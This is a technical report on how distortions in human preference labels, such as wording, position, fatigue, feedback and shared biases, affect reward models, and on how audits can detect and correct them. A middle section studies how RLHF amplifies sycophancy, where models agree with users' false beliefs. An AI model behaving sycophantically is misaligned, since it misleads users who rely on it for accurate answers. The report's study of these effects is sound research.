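Accuracy also shows how often a reward model is wrong, but not by how much. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary reward model with one that had also learned from raters' judgments of how strong their preferences were. On RewardBench, a public test for reward models, the ordinary model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the other 282. The ordinary model's errors averaged 3.8 points and reached as much as 20, while the other model's averaged 0.5 and never exceeded 2.5. Part of this difference in size may come from the scale of the scores, since dividing every score by ten would shrink the errors without correcting any of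 them.

In Wu's experiment, a developer would have had little reason to suspect a problem at 10% corruption. The clean small model was right on only about 67% of the 8,552 test pairs, with a margin of error of about one point either way. A developer with no clean model for comparison would just see an accuracy of 66% or 67%. Wu puts the existing error in HH-RLHF at 10–15% of labels, so his swaps came on top of that.

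The problem is worse in real projects, because the test labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels, answering the same question on the same screen. Suppose a phrase in the instructions leads raters to choose the worse response on 15 of every 100 pairs. A reward model that copies the raters perfectly scores 100% on held-out labels, while one that always identifies the better response scores 85%, so the developer would keep the first model. Wu's test labels did not share the errors he had added, so accuracy in his experiment could at least rise when the model improved and fall when it got worse.

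### Errors that raters share

Random label swaps favour no particular kind of response, so it takes many of them to do visible damage. Far fewer errors are enough when they all favour the same feature. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes a reward model that preferred responses with lists 51% of the time. That figure rose to 77.5% when the researchers added pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the other did not, though these pairs made up only 0.7% of the data. The added pairs were unusually pure examples of the bias. Among real raters, the bias would be mixed with many other differences between responses, so each biased label would probably have less effect.

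Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk provide a formula for labels that depend on the conditions in which raters work. They are interested in the rater's state, such as being fresh or under strain, but the state could just as well be the wording a rater saw, the order of the responses or the last message from a reviewer. Write d(s) for the gap between the scores that a rater in state s would give to A and B. The share of labels for A is then an average over all the states in the data:

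Share choosing A = average over s of 1 / (1 + e^(−d(s)))

The reward model has to represent this mixture with a single gap. Suppose half the labels come from raters for whom A is better by 2 and half from raters for whom B is better by 1. The first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second 27%, so A wins about 57% of the labels. The model therefore learns a gap of 0.3 in A's favour, which matches neither group's view and is smaller than the average of their two gaps, 0.5.

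In the simplest version, some of the labels come from shifted conditions and the rest from normal ones. If f is the fraction of shifted labels and δ is how far the conditions move the probability of choosing A, then

Share choosing A = normal share + f × δ

Suppose raters would normally split 50–50 between responses A and B. If a fifth of the labels come from conditions that make raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, A's share rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 3 points, to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't change that share.

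Correlated errors leave the shift at 3 points but make it much harder to measure. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, supply about as much information as 48 independent raters.

These figures are only illustrations, because the paper gives no data for its hypothesis about strain. But the formula doesn't depend on that hypothesis. It applies wherever a condition shifts choices in one direction, as the questions and displays did in the delivery-van experiments.

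### How training amplifies a shared bias

A shift from 50% to 53% in the share of labels favoring response A gives A an advantage of only 0.12 in the reward model's scores. The last stage of training can turn this into a much larger difference in what the language model writes. In theory, that stage multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. An advantage of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of A over the other response by e^(0.12/λ).

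Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's mistaken belief in 20% of its responses and corrects the user in the other 80%. With unbiased labels, both kinds of response would get the same score, but the raters' bias makes agreement score 0.12 higher.

| Penalty (λ) | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Responses that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 73% |

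With a weak penalty, a bias that moved labels by 3 points moves the model's behaviour by more than 50.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has signalled. They prove that training increases it on a given prompt exactly when the average of e^(score/λ) is higher among the agreeing responses than among the correcting ones. When the penalty (λ) is strong, the result depends on which group has the higher average score. When it is weak, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if agreeing responses score lower on average. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has very little sycophancy to amplify.

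They then trace the scores back to the labels. The relevant comparisons pair an agreeing response with a correcting one. For each pair, the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response are positive if the probability is above 50% and negative if it is below. If the average log-odds across these pairs are positive, a reward model that fits the raters' choices will favour agreement.

A reward model can score correction above agreement even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response over the correcting one 60% of the time on nine pairs but only 2% of the time on a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the log-odds are +0.41 on each of the nine pairs and −3.89 on the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and the reward model scores correction higher. A wording that made raters a little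 more tolerant of the dangerous answer could reverse the direction of training.

Shapira and colleagues tested the second half of this chain on factual questions to which they had added a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, which were the majority.

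The experiment did not measure how raters had judged comparable pairs. The claim that biased labels lead to biased scores is derived mathematically, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. Raters' bias could plausibly cause the lean towards agreement, but the lean might also come from a reward model failing to recognise the correct answer.

### Weighting labels by confidence

If some labels are worse than others, an obvious remedy is to give the better ones more weight. Weighting labels by raters' stated confidence, which the AISI agenda proposes to study, is statistically sound provided that the confidence tracks accuracy.

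Suppose one rater, who is right 80% of the time, chooses response A, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, choose B. Assume the raters make mistakes independently and that, before anyone judges, A and B are equally likely to be better. If A is better, the chance of these choices is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. If B is better, it is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072. A simple majority vote would pick B, although the chance that B is better is only 0.072 / (0.128 + 0.072) = 36%.

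Adding up weights gives the same answer. Each rater's vote has a weight equal to the log-odds that the rater is right, which is 1.39 for the 80% rater and 0.41 for each of the others. B's total is 0.81 and A's is 1.39. The difference of 0.58 in A's favour corresponds to a 36% chance for B.

Now suppose a message tells the pair that others agreed with them, and both report 80% confidence, much as mistaken eyewitnesses became more certain after hearing "Good". A developer who trusts these reports gives each of them a weight of 1.39. The total weight is then 2.77 for B and 1.39 for A, and the rule gives an 80% chance that B is better. The true chance is still 36%, because the raters' accuracy hasn't changed. A reward model trained on the 80% figure would learn a gap of 1.4 in favour of B, which is probably the worse response.

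A developer could avoid this by basing the weights on raters' measured accuracy, for example on gold questions, instead of on what raters report. But both kinds of weight are correct only if raters make mistakes independently. If the pair chose B because both followed the same hint on the screen, the second vote adds no information, and the chance that B is better is only 27%.

### Results from training with confidence and strength

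In preference labelling, raters tend to agree more when they say they are confident. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three raters judged each pair and marked their choices as a guess, a leaning or certain. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa), was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. The higher agreement doesn't show that the confident raters were right.

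In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested whether using raters' confidence improves training on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 raters recorded how confident they were. One version left out the least confident labels. Another ignored confidence and estimated each rater's reliability from the labels themselves. This second method starts with a provisional verdict on each pair, calculates how often each rater matches those verdicts, recalculates the verdicts with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Pairs on which reliable raters disagree then count for less in training. The table gives the trained models' win rates against fixed opponents on two automated benchmarks.

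| Training on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels count equally | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Least confident labels removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighted by estimated reliability | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Removing hesitant labels helped slightly on two measures and hurt slightly on the third. Using estimates of rater reliability did better on all three. However, raters count as reliable under this method when they match verdicts derived from everyone's labels. If most raters share an error, the few who avoid it will look unreliable and their labels will count for less.

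*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with strength ratings. Its method ranks pairs by preference strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in reward. Ranking pairs by whether a rater called the preference "clear" or "slight" added 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, which was not statistically significant. Ranking them by agreement among the four raters who judged each pair added 3.0 points. Ranking them by response time, which often reflects how easy a choice was, did not help, perhaps because raters also had to answer several other questions about each pair. Both studies used MultiPref, so their results may reflect the habits of the same 227 people.

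Weighting labels by an AI model's confidence has produced larger gains. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small language model on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and had it label the remaining pairs. They weighted each new label by the gap between the small model's scores for the two responses. A larger model trained on these weighted labels scored higher on a separate reward model than one trained on human labels. Flattering feedback can't inflate the small model's confidence as it might a rater's, but the small model can still learn biases from the human labels. If those labels favoured lists, it could be most confident about pairs in which only one response has a list.

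#### Strength ratings in training

Developers already use strength ratings in training. According to Afsharrad and colleagues, Meta tried requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences when it trained Llama 2. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project gave pairs with stronger preferences up to three times the weight, and Wang and colleagues used similar weighting when they trained reward models on the later HelpSteer3 labels. Such weighting gives raters who choose strong verdicts more influence than cautious raters. If one vendor's raters in that project chose stronger verdicts because of the feedback they received, their labels counted for more without being any better.

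The strength of a preference can matter for a reason unrelated to reliability. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method can always find the model people like best from binary choices alone, because correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake both count as one win. They collected more than 25,000 judgements from five raters on how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Raters reported that naming a price made each comparison only 6–10% slower, and models trained on the prices scored higher on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

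Afsharrad and colleagues' reward model learns from the data how large a score gap corresponds to "slightly better", "better" and so on, instead of using fixed weights. The best version of this method had a higher average on RewardBench than all three fixed schemes it was compared with in three of six combinations of model and dataset, so its advantage is less consistent than the paper suggests. Moving strength ratings by one step had little effect. The average score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original ratings, even when the researchers altered every label. Replacing labels at random did more harm when a large share of them was altered.

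A project whose raters all exaggerate to about the same degree may therefore lose little. The researchers did not test ratings that are inflated mainly on wrong labels. Confirming feedback produced this pattern in eyewitnesses, raising confidence mainly among those who were mistaken. Learned cut-offs would probably not correct it, because they apply to every "much better" alike, whether justified or inflated.

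## How an audit can detect the distortions

Preference labels can look the same whether or not something has distorted them. If raters choose the longer response on 60% of pairs, they may have found it more useful, the question's wording may have influenced them, or the software may have kept showing it first. To separate these explanations, an auditor must vary one condition, hold the rest fixed and compare the labels. The methods come mainly from survey research and experimental psychology. They transfer well to preference labelling because they rely on random assignment, which works however raters make their choices.

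### Deciding what to look for

In *Introducing the Cognitive-Biases-in-Crowdsourcing Checklist*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) offer twelve questions for people designing crowdsourcing tasks, each targeting one bias. They adapted the list from business psychology. In their running example, workers decide whether products match the search "paella pan". One question is whether workers can see other people's opinions of an item. Another is whether they might fix on a reference point. After a run of products unrelated to cooking, for example, they may accept an ordinary saucepan as a paella pan. A third question concerns self-interest, since a bonus for every match would encourage workers to label products as matches.

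Draws and colleagues recommend going through the twelve-question checklist before collecting any data, then measuring the likely biases, reducing them where possible and describing them in the dataset's documentation. The checklist helps a designer think of problems but doesn't measure how large they are. None of its questions directly covers question wording or feedback after a judgement, so a preference project should add questions about both.

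### Recording what each rater saw

For every label, the software should log an anonymous rater ID, the exact version of the question and guidelines, which response came first, any hints on the screen, the pair's place in the session, and the times when the pair appeared and the rater answered. It should also log every feedback message and when the rater saw it. Collecting these records during the project takes almost no effort, and nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

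The log should keep the rater's original click separate from any later edit. Wu's experiment showed that comparing the stored labels with the original clicks finds recording errors much more reliably than asking raters to confirm their choices.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would also want records of raters' workload, breaks and previous assignments, to test whether strain affects their labels. Without them, an auditor has to use rough substitutes, such as the share of distressing prompts among a rater's recent items.

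### Randomising the wording and the order

In a split-ballot experiment, randomly chosen groups of raters answer different versions of the same question about the same pairs of responses. The auditor then compares the groups on an outcome that the wording could shift in a particular direction, such as the share of raters choosing the longer or more cautious response. The share choosing response A won't reveal the shift if the software assigns the names A and B at random, because it will be about 50% under any wording.

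The wordings also have to mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a fair comparison. They reject a comparison between "accurate" and "accurate and complete" because the second wording adds a requirement, so raters who understood both questions correctly might still give different labels.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if no one is removed from them afterward. The main analysis should therefore include everyone who received each version, even people who later fail a quiz like the one in the delivery-van experiments.

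The same approach works for the other distortions, with a different comparison for each.

| Suspected distortion | Comparison that reveals it | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | The same pairs under randomly assigned wordings | The wordings ask about different qualities, or one drove more raters to quit |
| Hint on the screen | Raters shown a right hint, a wrong hint or none | Raters reasonably treated the hint as evidence |
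| Position | Flipped duplicates: first place chosen twice against second place chosen twice | A few raters clicked one side without reading |
| Earlier items | The same pair after different, randomly chosen runs of pairs | Raters were learning how good or bad the responses get |
| Fatigue | The same pairs placed early for some raters and late for others | Practice, or raters settling on a new standard |
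| Feedback, effect on confidence | Later confidence with feedback shown and with feedback withheld | The message contained real evidence that the label was right |
| Feedback, effect on later labels | Later choices in the same two groups | Raters learned to do the task better |

An auditor who runs all seven tests at the usual 5% significance level has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing is wrong. The auditor can reduce that risk by naming the most important comparison in advance and repeating any surprising result on new pairs.

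### Repeating some pairs and flipping others

Showing raters some pairs twice measures how stable their labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making repeats 5–8% of each rater's work, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater, which is enough to raise suspicion about someone answering at random but too few to rank ordinary raters. A rater whose true match rate is 80% could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats. Someone who judges only 50 pairs would see two to four repeats, which provide almost no information about that person's stability.

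A flipped duplicate is a pair that the same rater judges again with the two responses swapped. Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs this way. On 910, they choose the same response both times. On 60, they choose the one shown first each time, and on the other 30, the one shown second.

Consistency of 91% sounds reassuring. Watts and colleagues inferred very low position bias from a figure of just over 90%, although they also found that verdicts split evenly between the two positions. But consistency shows only how often the choice changed. If raters were merely unsteady, the 90 changes would split about 45 to 45. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired choices, measures how far they depart from that:

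chi-square = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of 10 or more would arise by chance about 0.16% of the time. These raters have a clear position effect despite their high consistency. The last row of this table shows that raters can also have low consistency without a clear position effect.

| Same response both times | First place both times | Second place both times | Consistency | Chi-square |
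|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 60 | 30 | 91% | 10 |
| 910 | 45 | 45 | 91% | 0 |
| 700 | 150 | 150 | 70% | 0 |

The two counts also give the size of the effect. When the Bradley-Terry formula includes a position term, the difference in quality cancels out, and the position term equals half the natural logarithm of 60/30, or about 0.35. If two responses were equally good, these raters would choose the first about 59% of the time.

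An auditor who only counted how often the first response won would have missed this. When the same response wins in both orders, the pair adds one win to each position, so the first position wins only 1,030 of the 2,000 judgements, or 51.5%. As a plain count, that gives a chi-square of only 1.8. An even split between positions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that order had no effect, at least when most pairs have a clear winner.

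Comparing flipped pairs with ordinary repeats is also less sensitive than counting how many changes go in each direction. A position term of 0.35 lowers the match rate by at most 3 percentage points, and by much less when one response is clearly better. Ordinary repeats still show how inconsistent raters are when the display is unchanged.

When an audit repeats a pair with the order flipped, the software should randomise which response comes first in the original showing. If the newer model's response always came first originally, and raters later came to like that model less, they would switch to the older model's response, which now comes first. Their change of taste would then look like a position effect.

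The auditor should also count the changes by rater. If three people who always click the first response account for 30 of the 60, everyone else splits 30 to 30 and has no lean. In that case, the inattention of three people is distorting the labels.

The number of pairs also matters. With 100 flipped pairs and the same percentages, the counts would be about 6 and 3, and the chi-square would be 1. Choosing pairs of similar quality yields more changes for the same money, but the match rate on those pairs will understate how consistent raters are across the whole project.

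### How many labels a wording test needs

Suppose raters choose the longer response 50% of the time under one wording and 55% under another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the standard formula gives the number of independent labels needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Labels from the same rater are correlated, so an audit needs more of them than it would if they were independent. If each rater gives m labels with correlation ρ, the required number of labels is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and each group needs about 5,400 labels from 108 raters.

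The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the number of labels needed depends heavily on it. Each group needs about 3,100 labels at a correlation of 0.02 and about 9,200 at 0.1. A small pilot can provide a better estimate of the correlation. Assigning fewer labels to each rater reduces the number needed. With 10 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, about 2,300 labels per group are enough, but the project must then train more than twice as many people.

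#### Giving each rater both wordings

The auditor can use far fewer raters by showing each rater both wordings. Suppose each rater judges 25 pairs under one wording and 25 under the other, and the software assigns pairs to wordings at random. A rater's fondness for long responses then affects both halves and cancels out when the auditor subtracts one wording's share from the other's. In the simplest case, the auditor needs 1,560 × (1 − 0.05), or about 1,480, labels per wording. That takes about 60 raters in total, compared with 216 when each rater sees only one wording.

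In the simplest case, the wording affects all raters equally. If it affects some strongly and others not at all, the auditor needs more raters to estimate the average effect.

A rater who has spent 25 pairs looking for the "more thorough" response may keep looking for thoroughness when the question changes to "better", which would make the effect of the wording look smaller than it is. If the auditor randomises which wording comes first, they can check for this by comparing only the labels from each rater's first half.

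#### Raters who share working conditions

Raters at one vendor may also resemble one another because they share trainers, schedules and software. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters. It would ruin a test that gave each of two vendors a different wording, because any difference in the labels could come from the vendors, however many labels they produced. Randomising the wording within each vendor removes the problem.

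### Withholding feedback from a random group

To audit the effect of feedback, the auditor should ask raters how sure they are of their choice before they see the feedback. Afterwards, the auditor should ask how sure they are now and how sure they were when they chose. The earlier rating is the correct answer to the last question, so any consistent departure from it is a distortion of memory.

Raters can become more confident without feedback, so the auditor withholds the feedback message from a randomly chosen group, who answer the same questions at the same times as the other raters.

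When feedback messages are truthful, raters who learn that others agreed with them have probably judged easier pairs than raters who learn that others disagreed. Comparing these two groups would therefore mix the effect of the message with the difficulty of the pairs. To avoid this, the software can log the message that each rater whose feedback is withheld would have seen. The auditor can then compare raters who saw "most raters agreed" with raters for whom that message was logged but not shown.

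Gold questions have known answers, so the auditor can separate right labels from wrong ones. The figures below are invented and cover only labels for which the rater was told, or would have been told, that most raters agreed.

| Average confidence | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reported when choosing, both groups | 75% | 60% |
| Remembered later, message withheld | 77% | 62% |
| Remembered later, message shown | 83% | 78% |

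Here the message raises remembered confidence by 6 points for right labels and 16 points for wrong ones. This shrinks the confidence gap between them from 15 points to 5, so confidence becomes a much poorer guide to which labels are right. An auditor who checked only average confidence across all labels would miss most of the harm.

Asking raters how confident they are before they receive feedback may weaken the feedback's effect. Witnesses who thought about their certainty before hearing feedback were largely protected from it, at least in the short term. If a project normally asks about confidence only at the end of a batch, an audit that always asks beforehand could miss a serious problem in the project's ordinary practice. Half of the raters in each group should therefore skip the first confidence rating. Random assignment makes it likely that they started about as confident as the rest,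 so their later answers are still comparable.

The same groups can show whether feedback changes later labels. If raters who received feedback become more accurate on new gold questions, they have learned something about the task. If they only choose longer responses more often, without becoming more accurate, they have probably learned the reviewer's taste. Raters can't easily unlearn feedback, so the auditor can't switch it on and off for one person, as with wording, and has to compare separate groups, which takes a larger sample. Where raters talk to each other, as OpenAI's did in a chat room, whole teams should receive or miss the feedback together. A developer who wants every rater to be corrected can delay the feedback for a week instead of withholding it.

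Ghafouri and colleagues cover repeats, wording and order in detail, but not feedback. No published audit of preference labels appears to have withheld feedback at random.

### Repeat ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues applied their checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers chose these datasets because they could match similar items scored by the same person, which the more widely used preference datasets rarely allow. However, these scores are not preference labels, and a person may change their score on a 100-point scale without changing their mind about which of two responses is better.

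One paper counted a rater as inconsistent when they gave two very similar items scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, this happened in 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%). For PRISM, the main results give 136 of 683 (20%), but a later check with the same similarity threshold gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%). The paper does not reconcile the two figures, so PRISM's rate is unclear.

The researchers then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. They judged that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference to report. For example, one person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have applied different but reasonable standards, such as when scoring a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model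 at 87 and then 54. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view.

The researchers inferred these categories from the content, because nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. A greeting's score might also depend on what else was on the screen. Since the sample contains only contradictions, it can't show how common each cause is among ratings in general.

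PluriHarms allowed a different check, using four pairs of prompts in which one was plainly worse. In 7.9% of these comparisons, the rater rated the worse prompt at least 15 points less harmful. One person gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. It is hard to think of a moral view that would produce those scores, so such reversals are better evidence of error than different scores for two prompts that may not be equivalent.

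### Whether removing inconsistent raters discards real disagreement

In the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Removing these raters corrects the verdicts if they were guessing, but excludes their view if they held a minority opinion.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency without using repeated items. They sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as in a random set, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

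But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for safety advice to a request for instructions. One rater gives all five a score of 90. Another gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, according to how dangerous each request is. The measure treats the first rater as more consistent, although the second would give the same scores next week and has told the developer more about the requests. Removing the second rater also raises the average score from 70 to 90.

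Raters with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest, and inconsistency correlated with average harm ratings at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be more permissive. Part of the pattern may instead arise because some raters condemned everything on a sensitive theme while others distinguished between mild and severe requests, which would produce the same figures. The paper's summary also describes the 13.2 points as the effect of filtering, but this is the gap between the two halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

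The 18.6% is uncertain too. In the detailed results, the researchers compared the majority verdicts of five-rater panels with those of panels drawn from all raters. Using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or just under 19%, so the 18.6% may combine both.

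Whatever the right percentage is, 11 verdicts changed when the auditor left out the supposedly better raters. Some prompts are probably so close to the dividing line that any change of panel can change the verdict. A fairer test would compare these results with those from removing the same number of raters at random.

The researchers found no clear division between good and bad raters, and age, politics, education and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Filtering out inconsistent raters is therefore unlikely to exclude one demographic group, but it could exclude a point of view because the raters it removes are more permissive on average.

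An audit can repeat questions to check whether the permissive raters really disagree with the majority. If they give the same verdicts a few weeks later, under a different but equivalent wording, their disagreement is genuine. If their verdicts vary widely, the developer learned little from the original ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved individual raters' views could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks, so discarding stable dissent can make a model perform worse.

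Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10–20 raters about how they understand the criteria, and checking whether particular items work differently for different groups of people. Both checks are meant to catch raters who consistently apply the wrong standard, whom repeated items would miss. The paper reserves them for its most thorough level of audit, which adds at least 50% to the cost of labelling.

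### What a finished dataset can still show

Most people who use preference labels did not collect them, and they can test only what the collectors recorded.

| What the dataset includes | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Prompts, responses and choices | Which features of a response go with being chosen |
| Timestamps | Sudden changes in what raters choose |
| Rater IDs | Differences between raters and, with timestamps, drift within a session |
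| Display order | Whether one position wins more often |
| Pairs repeated by the same rater | Stability and, if some are flipped, the position effect |

An auditor cannot recover the display order from a dataset that stores only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. If the dataset stores a first and a second response, the auditor still has to find out whether they appeared on the screen in that order.

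*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the prompts, responses and choices. Software turns each of the two responses in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, reduces the difference to 32 features, of which about four apply to any given pair. A language model describes each feature in words after reading five pairs in which it is strong, and another model checks the description on 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much more often a response wins when it has more of the feature, holding any difference in length constant.

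Across seven datasets, the method found preferences that a developer might not expect. On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Jokes raised the chance of winning on LMArena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

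These contrasts can't show whether the question caused the difference, because the datasets also had different raters, prompts and responses. Movva and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, but they add that a model can learn a pattern whether or not it is causal, so the finding still matters for training.

An auditor could easily misread why raters penalise a trait. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. When researchers read the responses, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A dislike of environmentalism would also produce the 34-point drop, but 75% of these raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

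The method can't measure a preference for a feature on which the two responses never differ. PRISM and Community Alignment both told raters to start conversations about their values. But PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, which differed mostly in tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment prompted one model for answers with diverse values. An auditor might wrongly conclude that PRISM's raters didn't care about a value they rarely had a chance to choose.

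The method can't detect position effects because the researchers randomly swapped the two responses before the analysis. They also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numerical representations are unlikely to capture correctness, so the method can't show whether raters preferred a well-written falsehood. On average, the 32 features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so they leave out a good deal of what predicts raters' choices.

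An audit can detect much more when a dataset includes rater IDs. Raters in Community Alignment, which includes them, strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall. Movva and colleagues estimated each rater's preference separately and found that about 18% leaned toward paragraphs. Without IDs, those raters' choices would have looked like random error in a shared preference for bullet points.

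#### Traces of changing conditions

An auditor can use timestamps to check roughly for changes in working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden shifts in labelers' choices when the guidelines, the models or a vendor's policies changed, and for choices that change as the share of distressing prompts rises. The auditor must first account for changes in topic and in the models being compared. If the shift then disappears, strain on the labelers is less likely to have caused it. If it remains, strain is still only one possible cause, because a new guideline and a heavier workload may have begun in the same week.

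People without access to the labels can examine only the trained model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under strain will reward responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. They propose giving models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measuring how early and how strongly each response validates the user. An increase in validation on only the distressing prompts would fit their prediction, but a company might also have trained for that style deliberately. Their planned pilot uses Tulu 3, an open family of models for which GPT-4o supplied preference ratings, so it would test the measurements but not the effect of strain on human raters.

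### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely go further, because developers seldom publish the information an audit needs. D'Alonzo and colleagues judged OpenAI's disclosures inadequate. They also argue that current practice does not properly define whose opinions the labels are supposed to represent, and that developers' methods for combining and interpreting the answers have weaknesses.

Developers could disclose much more without exposing their raters or training data. Ghafouri and colleagues ask them to publish the results of consistency checks with each dataset, and the most useful results are often very short. For the flipped duplicates described earlier, a developer would need to release only three numbers: 910, 60 and 30.

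## How far the distortions can be corrected

A developer can use counts like 910, 60 and 30 to estimate a position effect and remove it from the scores. Most other distortions are harder to undo, because a finished preference label doesn't show what the rater would have chosen under another wording or without a reviewer's comment. Preventing them usually takes less work. The evidence for prevention comes from labelling experiments and eyewitness psychology. Researchers have mostly tested statistical repair on simulations, or on preference data to which they deliberately added errors.

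### Preventing distortions while collecting labels

Showing each response first in half of the comparisons takes almost no extra effort, nearly cancels a modest position effect and makes the labels easier to interpret. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), raters compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Excluding ties, they preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. This is a sizeable position effect if software assigned the letters at random, but if one model's responses were usually labelled A, they may simply have been better.

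Flipped duplicates would distinguish the two explanations, but they cost as much as new labels. The PRIMEAPE raters earned about $25 an hour and took 12 minutes per pair, so each pair cost about $5. Showing 1,000 pairs a second time would cost about $5,000. An ordinary preference label should be cheaper, because these raters gave five verdicts on each pair and explained each one in writing.

Using several wordings limits the influence of any single phrase. Suppose three versions of a question lead raters to choose the longer response on 50%, 55% and 63% of pairs. Dividing the pairs evenly among the three versions produces labels that favor the longer response 56% of the time, compared with 63% if a project uses only the last version. The 56% figure isn't necessarily right, since there may be no neutral wording, but the spread shows that the labels depend on the question. In the delivery-van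 experiment, changing one sentence moved labels by about 10 points. Using several versions adds work, mostly in drafting and piloting. The main risk is that the versions measure different qualities, so that the reward model learns a blend that no rater was asked to judge.

If raters record their confidence on the same screen as the label, later feedback on that pair can't change the confidence rating. This precaution hardly needs experimental support, although the large effects of confirming feedback on eyewitnesses show how much it could matter. It should add only a few seconds per pair, since Whitfill and Slocum's raters slowed only slightly even when they had to put a price on their preferences. Feedback on earlier pairs can still make a rater more confident about later ones.

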